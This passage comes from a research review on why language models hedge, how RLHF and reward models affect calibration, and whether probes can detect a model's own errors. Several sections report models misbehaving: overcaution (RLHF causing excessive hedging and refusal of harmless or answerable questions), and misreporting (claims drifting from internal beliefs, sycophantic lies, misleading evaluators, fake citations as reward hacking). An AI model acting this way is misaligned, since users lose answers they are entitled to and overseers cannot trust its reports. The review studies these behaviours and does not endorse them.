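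*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and it overstates its premise that truth has no effect on the reward, since raters often notice errors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes large gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after RLHF. DeVilling's mechanism also predicts missing hedges, because raters punish doubt, but it doesn't explain why a model would write "may" about Ortvik's second novel. Anyone who doubts that such hedges are reports has to argue that the model copied them from human text or find some other reward for hedging.

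### Weasel words and the Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a measurement. For each of many statements, they recorded the model's internal belief *p*, the probability it gave to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said false. The Bullshit Index is

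$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because someone who always says the opposite of what they believe has to keep track of what they believe.

They applied the index to small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The models' beliefs changed much less than their claims, which suggests that the training made them less likely to report their beliefs faithfully, without confusing them about the facts.

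This result is evidence against the broadest form of the argument. Both versions of each model came out of next-token training, so an argument based on that training should apply equally to both. Yet before RLHF, the models' claims followed the facts they had been given fairly well. The association was 0.575 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and RLHF lowered it to 0.269. A model's indifference to truth therefore varies in degree and depends on its training.

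Liang and colleagues also count weasel words, vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as a form of bullshit. One of their examples is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." After RLHF, weasel words became 26.8% more common in the shopping task and about 10% more common on two other sets of prompts. They appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions about political opinions and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's.

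These counts show that hedging can grow for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as pleasing a customer or avoiding a political argument, but not that any particular hedge is empty. A language model, o3-mini, labelled the weasel words from the text alone, without access to the assistant's internal belief, so it could count an honest "may" as one. Human raters barely agreed with one another about the four main forms of bullshit, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

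### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known training evidence is the pair of GPT-4 plots that Kalai and colleagues use in their argument about base models. The plots cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, running the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks user and assistant turns. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after post-training and 0.22 with the chat format added, although accuracy rose at each step. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06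 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps to locate the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were both better calibrated than a third trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper's explanation is that the loss in the preference stage, unlike the loss in the first two stages, isn't a proper scoring rule.

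All these results concern the probabilities behind the answers. They show that post-training makes models overconfident, but they don't show that it makes the models' wording meaningless. If every answer gains 15 points of confidence, calibration gets worse but the answers keep the same ranking from safe to risky.

A second finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues comes closer to the sceptic's claim. They showed each post-trained model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's own turn or in the user's, but the question and answer were identical, so the evidence was the same. On a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to 0–100, the models were on average 27 points more confident in answers in the assistant's turn. The gap was 18 points when they stated percentages and 16 when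 the researchers measured the probability of the word "true" directly.

Much of the expressed confidence therefore came from the role the model was playing. The effect was largest when models expressed confidence in words, as a sceptic would predict, but it varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, it was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### How reward models score a hedge

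In RLHF, people rate only a small share of the answers. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the far larger number of answers the language model produces in training. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the language model learns to avoid hedges.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies phrased in 30 common ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, phrases of certainty such as "I'm sure it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

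They then examined the human preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with phrases of certainty. So the annotators preferred answers that didn't mention confidence to those that expressed either doubt or certainty. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments still took such answers as confident.

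Models changed in the direction these scores would predict. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than phrases of certainty, and versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

Numerical confidence scores have a similar effect on reward models. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a random confidence score to each. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had a score of 7 to 10 and the better one a score of 0 to 3, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

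The effect on the trained language models was less clear. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error was lower after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. This is partly because accuracy often rose, and a model that is nearly always confident is better calibrated when it is right more often. One of their two remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other scores the answer without its confidence figure, then raises the reward if the model was confident and the answer scored above the running average. With the second remedy, the model's calibration error on a set of common-sense questions was 0.05, compared with 0.17 after ordinary RLHF.

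### Removing the penalty

Reward models have improved since then, but the bias remains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on four question sets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

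All five broke this order. They generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. They also picked the right answer over a wrong one less often when the right answer was the hedged one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues looked inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the reply as a long list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists over replies with the hedge and over the same replies without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *d* that stands for hedging. They then removed the part of *h* that lies along it before the model computed the score:

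$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

The table gives the penalty on hedged right answers in percentage points. A negative figure means a slight preference for the hedge.

| Reward model | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

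The first row is the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024. It is by far the weakest of the five at telling good answers from bad, and the four better models all penalize hedges more.

After the correction, average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected reward model also treated hedges more sensibly, preferring the plain version of the right answer when it could identify that answer and mostly preferring the hedged version when it could not. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would produce better hedges or only more hedges.

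This evidence weakens the version of the sceptical view in which models hedge because hedges please raters. If that were so, reward models should score hedges highly, but all of those tested score them low. Training for safety may still reward vagueness that training for general preference penalises, since the *GPT-4 Technical Report* notes that RLHF can make a model overcautious on harmless requests, including by "excessively hedging". For an ordinary factual question like the one about Ortvik, though, a meaningless "may" more likely comes from the text the model learned from.

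### Whether a trained habit can carry information

Hedges that a model learned in training are still informative if the model uses them more often when it is less sure. Sceptics therefore can't conclude that hedges carry no information just from how the model learned them.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. For 50 of them, its replies nearly always agree, and 90% of the answers are right. For the other 50, its replies conflict, and 40% of the answers are right. The table compares three patterns of hedging.

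| Pattern | Hedges on the 50 firm answers | Hedges on the 50 shaky answers | Hedged answers right | Plain answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 5 | 20 | 50% | 70% |
| After RLHF removes four hedges in five | 1 | 4 | 50% | 66% |
| Hedging as pure style | 10 | 10 | 65% | 65% |

In the second row, a penalty has made hedges rare, but a hedge still means what it did before. The plain answers have become less reliable because they now include 46 of the 50 shaky ones. The sceptic's claim is true only of the third row. Researchers can't distinguish these patterns just by counting hedges before and after training. They also need to know which answers were hedged.

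The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues allows a rough check. In a third of the scenarios, the assistant had no information about the feature the customer asked for, so the honest reply was that it didn't know. Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B gave an uncertain reply in 62.3% of these scenarios, compared with 8.8% of those where it knew the product had the feature and 26.3% of those where it knew the product lacked it. After RLHF, the figures were 9.7%, 1.0% and 6.3%. Uncertain replies became far rarer, but 57% of those that remained came from scenarios where the assistant really didn't know, compared with 64% before. If uncertain replies were given at random, that share would be 33%. This looks much more like the second row of the table than the third.

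Zhou and colleagues asked nine deployed models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, multiple-choice questions with four options, and used dozens of prompts to draw out expressions of confidence. Answers with hedges were right 32% of the time, and answers with phrases of certainty were right 53% of the time. The wording was badly overconfident, but it still gave some information about which answers were more likely to be right.

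A sceptic could fairly reply that some of the 21-point gap may come from differences between models, even if no single model hedged its own weaker answers more. The figure pools all nine models, and the two that hedged more than they expressed certainty, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, were among the smaller ones. Smaller models also make more mistakes. Subject matter could have a similar effect, if models hedge on topics where human writers hedge and those topics happen to be hard.

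In two of the biased reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the preference for high stated confidence was partly tied to whether the answer was right. Completely removing this preference reduced the correlation between the confidence level the model favoured and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13 in one model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the other.

### What would refute each side

The sceptical view contains two claims that need different tests. The first is that hedges are useless to the reader. To refute it, researchers would have to show that a single model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged answers to questions of the same type.

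The other claim is that even useful hedges don't report anything about the model. Hedging whenever a question is about an obscure person, the rule Yona and colleagues warn about, could help readers without reporting anything about the model. Refuting this claim requires changing what the model knows while keeping the question the same.

Suppose Ortvik did have a second novel, and researchers trained the model on a few hundred library catalogue records that list it. Catalogue records contain no full sentences, so the model would learn the fact without learning a way to word it. The researchers would also train it on the same number of records about an equally obscure novelist, giving only her publisher's address. Once the model named Ortvik's second novel in every sample, they would ask about both writers' second novels in the same words. If "may" disappeared only from the answers about Ortvik,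 its use would have depended on what the model knew, and the sceptic would be wrong. If "may" stayed in both sets of answers, or disappeared equally from both, the opponent would have to concede that the hedge was a matter of style for this kind of question.

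## Whether models can tell what they do not know

A model can hedge or abstain based on what it knows only if something inside it differs between answers it has learned and answers it has guessed. If nothing in the model marks Ortvik's first novel as better grounded than *The Tidewater Ledger*, it cannot learn under any scoring rule to state the former plainly and hedge or omit the latter. The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose work well only if models can identify most of their own guesses, and Yona and colleagues doubt that they can.

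### Four ways of reading the signal

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Software multiplies these probabilities, often adjusting for length so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. A low score means the model had many plausible ways to continue, but some of them may differ only in wording. For example, "It came out in 1994" and "She published it in 1994" split the probability even though they give the same year.

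Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The software draws several answers, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

where *p_g* is the share of answers in group *g*. Suppose ten replies about Ortvik's second novel split into groups of three, three, two and two. The entropy is then 1.37. If all ten give the same title in ten different wordings, it is zero, which is also what a well-known fact would score. Semantic entropy therefore cannot detect an error that the model always repeats.

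A third method is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer and recorded the probability it gave to the word "True", a measure known as P(True). This can catch an answer that the model gives every time but rates as doubtful when asked to check it. Commercial models often don't show users their probabilities, but users can ask for a percentage instead. Asking after the model has answered helps. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence in mathematics was 0.50 before it solved the problem and 0.79 afterwards, although the gains for factual recall were modest. Stated confidence may also measure something other than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which it was a better predictor of whether a model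 would later abstain than of whether the model was right.

The last method is to train a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. A simple probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the activations at one token and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to answers they have already marked right or wrong. A probe can use information that never reaches the model's words. It can also learn something that merely accompanies errors in the training examples, such as an obscure subject.

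### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared all four methods on trivia and science questions, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question they drew 15 extra answers. They counted an error as repeated if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and question sets.

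| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because they are defined by agreement between answers. It can even fall below chance, since some right answers vary and so look less certain than the errors. The drop for P(True) and the probes is more informative, because the definition does not force it. *Confidently Wrong* reported a similar result on financial questions. Among answers that a model gave eight times out of eight, signals taken from its output fell towards chance, while a probe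 that read the activations before the answer began still reached 0.70–0.73. Results on a second set of questions were too uncertain to establish that the probe had an advantage.

The last row of the table shows the benefit of feeding the answer to a different model and reading that model's activations too. This helps because models seldom share their repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. But the extra information comes from a second model, so the benefit is weak evidence about whether the first model can recognise its own mistakes.

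These results also mean that a discrimination score depends on the mix of errors in the test. AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, so a method that scores 0.93 on one kind of error and 0.69 on a harder kind will score 0.90 overall if one error in eight is the harder kind, and 0.81 if half are. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, *Too Consistent to Detect* found that varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. A better model could therefore get a lower discrimination score because it makes fewer of the errors that are easy to detect.

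Web search can add confident errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, rewrote the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible falsehoods. The models often switched from mostly right to mostly wrong answers without becoming less certain. When a passage claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, Qwen2.5 7B named him as president and gave the first token a higher score than it had given "Joe" without a passage.

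### What abstention costs

Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC figures for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the *Nature* paper, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68–0.72 when writing biographies, the closest of these tasks to the question about Ortvik.

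To see the practical drawbacks of such scores, they simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right answers from a distribution that leans high and scores for the wrong ones from a distribution that leans low. The two overlap a great deal, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. They then applied a correction that made the scores almost perfectly calibrated, and raised the confidence needed to answer until only 5 questions in 100 received a wrong answer. The table shows the approximate results per 100 questions, along with their figures for scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

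| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without abstention | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 36 | 39 (52%) | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 (28%) | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 or more | over 71 | under 4 (5%) | 5 | under 24 |

The 5% target counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. In the 0.71 row, a user would see 41 answers, and 5 of them, or 12%, would be wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers a user sees would leave only about 2 of the 75 right answers. That figure depends heavily on the shape the simulation assumes for the highest confidence scores, where a real model may do better.

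Good calibration doesn't prevent these losses. Consider two models that each answer 100 questions and get 75 right.

| Model | Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| A | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 96% | 72 | 3 |
| B | 25 | 12% | 3 | 22 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Reducing model A's errors to 5 requires withholding every answer it gave at 60% confidence, including 30 right ones. Withholding the answers model B gave at 12% confidence removes only 3 right answers and leaves 3 errors. The AUROC is 0.70 for A and 0.92 for B. Calibration requires 60% of the answers in A's lower group to be right, but it doesn't identify which ones are.

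Model A and the simulated model have almost the same AUROC, but Model A loses 40% of its right answers while the simulated model loses 52%, so AUROC alone doesn't determine what share of right answers a model loses. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers kept against errors allowed.

### Scores above 0.85

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Yona and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that 0.95 is far above any result reported for tasks that depend on knowledge.

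*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained probes to estimate the probability that each token in a long, detailed answer belongs to something invented. The training labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web and marked each name, date and citation as supported or not. In the reply about Ortvik, a working probe would flag the words *The Tidewater Ledger* as the model wrote them. On long answers from the 70B model, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. These scores may understate what the probes can do, because in a test with planted errors the labelling missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

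Even so, Obeso and colleagues found the tradeoff that the simulation predicts. Their best probes caught about 70% of invented entities when set to wrongly flag 10% of real ones. They also used the probes to stop answers to SimpleQA questions. Without a probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using a probe to reduce its errors meaningfully also stopped about half of its correct answers.

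The probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This makes them more practical but complicates the claim that they detect a model's awareness of its own guesses. When a probe on one model detects details that another model made up, it must be using the first model's knowledge of the subject or general signs of fabrication.

Some current models also have an AUROC above 0.85. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the probabilities from GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an AUROC of 0.895. Of the 979 answers to which it assigned a probability of at least 90%, 26 were wrong. Solar Decide, another model in the same test, was wrong on 110 of 1,017 such answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-6 Sol without reasoning and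 0.87 with a medium amount, but the two intervals are wide and overlap. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.92 for GPT-5, but this figure is based on 108 answers, of which about six were wrong.

In these tests the models chose from a list of options, which can make discrimination look better than it is. If a model works out an answer that isn't on the list, the list reveals the mistake. An open-ended question provides no such check. Good discrimination in one subject also may not carry over to another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 frontier models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One model had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but its AUROC was 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, about chance, on natural science.

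### Reasoning before stating confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 32B had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.68 for the ordinary version, although the two were about equally accurate. On a second set of factual questions, the reasoning version was less accurate (57% against 64%) but still had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

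The reasoning itself seems to cause the improvement. Stated confidence became steadily more accurate as the reasoning went on, and less accurate when Yoon and colleagues removed the passages in which the model considered alternatives or backtracked. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped much less. If a model's reasoning goes through three possible titles for Ortvik's second novel, it contains some evidence that the model doesn't know the title.

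This is good evidence that models have information about their errors that they don't use when they answer quickly. But reasoning has not yet raised the top scores on factual questions, where the reasoning models scored between 0.72 and 0.81. Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which extended reasoning led to more hallucinations and less abstention, so a model may get better at stating its doubts and still answer more questions that it should decline.

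### Whether models encode more than they express

Critics of the ceiling argue that models already represent the truth internally and that researchers need better ways to extract it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence in *Inside-Out*. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right one higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a probe on its activations ranks answers better than every method based on output probabilities.

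One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, drawing 1,000 answers to each. In every model, a probe of the model's internal states measured more knowledge than the best output-based method. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's usual answer.

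However, deciding which questions to decline is harder than ranking the answers to one question. Suppose a probe scores the true title of one writer's second novel at 0.4 and every false title lower. On the question about Ortvik, which has no true answer, it scores the invented title *The Tidewater Ledger* at 0.5 and the other invented titles lower. The probe ranks the first writer's titles correctly, but any threshold that accepts the true title also accepts *The Tidewater Ledger*. Abstention therefore requires scores that are comparable across questions, including those with no true answer.

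### Probes on unfamiliar topics

Some probes trained on one subject also work on others. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain their results. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording was 49% accurate.

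Other probes transfer poorly to questions unlike their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and got AUROCs of only 0.39–0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets at once recovered much of the loss in newer models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred across most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together restored good performance. They conclude that models have some general directions for truth and others specific to a domain. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the instructions in the prompt can also change how well a probe generalises.

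When a probe fails to transfer to a new task, that doesn't show that the model has no internal signal about its errors. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which a probe trained to detect intentional misleading of evaluators did not work on models that had learned to mislead unintentionally. Before testing whether activations reveal fabricated citations, Naboulsi therefore committed to treating a near-chance score as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as evidence that the models had no such signal. Developers can avoid relying on transfer for citations by collecting labelled examples of invented ones. Doing so for every topic users might raise is much harder, and Yona and colleagues are sceptical that one representation of truth covers all rare facts.

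*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the results are uneven because activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, which often but not always goes with being right. When a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it draws on a strong link between the two names, the same link it uses to say correctly that he worked there. It has no such link when it invents a birthplace for someone it has barely encountered.

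The researchers separated errors associated with the person's name from unassociated ones by blocking information from the name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. They classed an error as associated if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. For Llama 3 8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91–0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.58–0.69. After the model was trained to refuse, it declined to answer in 82% of the cases with unassociated errors and 33% of those with associated errors. It also refused some questions it had previously answered correctly.

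Among the least-known subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. *The Tidewater Ledger* is therefore probably an invention that a probe can detect. Among the best-known subjects, which people are likely to ask about most, 14% of answers were associated errors.

### Detection without better behaviour

Manas Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues take this as further evidence that a model can't report errors it doesn't represent. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model might represent an error and still not learn to report it. The refusal experiment is stronger evidence, because Cheang and colleagues trained directly on factual errors and found that the training failed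 on the same errors that the probes could not find.

Good detection doesn't guarantee good answers either. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise questions that can't be answered from the information given, which is a different task from recognising wrong answers. The probes scored 0.94–0.98 on the question type they were trained on. Using them to decide when the model should abstain gave better results than no intervention, but worse results than a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when unsure.

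### What would settle the dispute

The ceiling is a conjecture about every possible method, so one sufficiently good method would refute it. Researchers would have to fix the method in advance and test it on obscure facts from topics it had not been trained on, with repeated errors included. If it cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of questions and lost fewer than 5% of the right answers, Yona and colleagues would be wrong. The test would also need a control that uses only the wording of the questions, because word frequencies alone identified unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94 in the data that Kamiński and colleagues used. The 0.98 result on TriviaQA doesn't meet these conditions, because the training data included TriviaQA questions.

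Confirming the ceiling would take longer. Researchers could train probes on more and more labelled errors from hundreds of topics and from models of increasing size, then plot how well the probes detect repeated errors on topics held back for testing. If the curve kept rising, the methods would be the limit. If it levelled off well below 0.95 at every model size, models would most likely be storing many falsehoods the same way they store facts, and finding those errors would require a source outside the model.

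## Why invented names, books and events come in tentative wording

A probe could probably detect that *The Tidewater Ledger* is invented, but the model in the example produced the title anyway and put "may" in front of it.

Most false statements come without a hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models, both in full and with the key name removed. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

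These figures cover wrong short answers of every kind, many of which name something real. A search found no direct count of how often invented names, books and events are hedged. *PhantomBench* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it tests whether models abstain, not whether they hedge. It builds nonexistent terms and names from parts of real ones, removes any that appear in a very large collection of web text, and asks models about the rest. Audits of invented references check whether the cited work exists, but not how the surrounding text is worded. Any explanation of hedged inventions therefore has to combine findings about hedging with separate findings about invention.

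### From an obscure name to a plot summary

The name in the question affects how the reply is likely to begin. An obscure name makes "may also have written" more likely, because people often use such phrases in notes on little-known writers. An internal signal that the name is unfamiliar could have the same effect.

The hedge does not make a title less likely to follow. "She also wrote" and "She may also have written" both need a title to complete them, and next-token training makes a plausible title the most likely continuation of each. The table gives made-up figures for 100 replies about each of two writers, assuming that a title follows either opening 95% of the time.

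| | Famous novelist | Ortvik |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that open with "She also wrote" | 80 | 20 |
| Replies that open with "She may also have written" | 20 | 40 |
| Replies that mention no other book | 0 | 40 |
| Titles stated plainly | 76 | 19 |
| Titles with a hedge | 19 | 38 |

The model hedges two-thirds of the titles it attributes to Ortvik, compared with one-fifth of those it attributes to the famous novelist. Hedges and invented titles occur together because an obscure name makes the model more likely to hedge and also means it has no real title to give. In this example, hedging neither causes nor prevents the model from giving a title.

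Once the title is in the text, it affects the probability of everything after it. *The Tidewater Ledger* suggests a coast and some old account books, so a plot about a harbour clerk becomes likely. Titles often come with a year in brackets, so a year becomes likely too. The hedge often appears only once. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly use about one hedging phrase per sentence, even when they aren't told to limit themselves.

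Suppose the model writes, "She may also have written *The Tidewater Ledger* (1998). It follows a harbour clerk who finds a second set of accounts." Assume that one in ten such titles is real, and that for a real book the model independently gets the year right 50% of the time and the plot right 40% of the time. The whole passage is then right 2% of the time. The plot is the least reliable part, but the sentence describing it has no hedge.

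### What the hedge covers

Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition. A common test is to deny the sentence, turn it into a question and hedge it, then see which assumptions remain. "Ortvik wrote *The Tidewater Ledger*", "Ortvik didn't write *The Tidewater Ledger*", "Did Ortvik write *The Tidewater Ledger*?" and "Ortvik may have written *The Tidewater Ledger*" differ on whether Ortvik wrote the book, but all four normally presuppose that it exists.

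Names and phrases that begin with "the" or "her" usually carry this kind of assumption, while phrases that begin with "a" usually do not. A small difference in grammar can therefore change what a hedge covers.

| Wording | What the hedge leaves open | What the sentence takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure of the year, but her novel *The Tidewater Ledger* won a prize." | The year | The novel exists and is hers |
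| "*The Tidewater Ledger* is probably her best novel." | How good it is | The novel exists and is hers |
| "She may have written *The Tidewater Ledger*." | Who wrote it | The novel exists |
| "She may have written a second novel called *The Tidewater Ledger*." | Whether there is a second novel, and its title | She wrote a first novel |

The defender is right that "may" commits the model to very little in the last wording, but the critic is right that "may" qualifies only the authorship in the wording above it. A speaker can also cancel the assumption that the book exists by adding "if there is such a book", but a model is unlikely to add this unless its internal state reflects doubt about the book's existence.

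Even without a presupposition, readers may not know which detail a hedge applies to. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example of a birth date stated as "probably March 10, 1879", which could express doubt about the day, the month or the year. If a sentence gives a book's author, title, publisher and date with only one "probably", the reader has to guess which of them it applies to.

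Sadi and colleagues gave each reply a single label for its wording, so a reply that expresses doubt only about the year of an invented book would count as hedged. The share of wrong answers in which the hedge applies to the actual mistake may therefore be lower than the reported 24.7%.

Questions also contain assumptions. "What is Ortvik's second novel about?" assumes that she wrote one, and a direct answer accepts that assumption. The incomplete questions in the study by Sadi and colleagues relied on assumptions too. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which assumes that the chief has already been identified. The models asked for clarification or declined in 34% of cases and answered the rest. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated which person or thing the model had assumed, or noted that something was missing.

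Removing the name from the questions raised the error rate among answers from 39% to 52%. The models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore guessed more often without clearly hedging more when wrong, and they seldom mentioned the missing name.

### Features for known and unknown names

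In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the earliest detailed evidence that models represent whether a name is familiar. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

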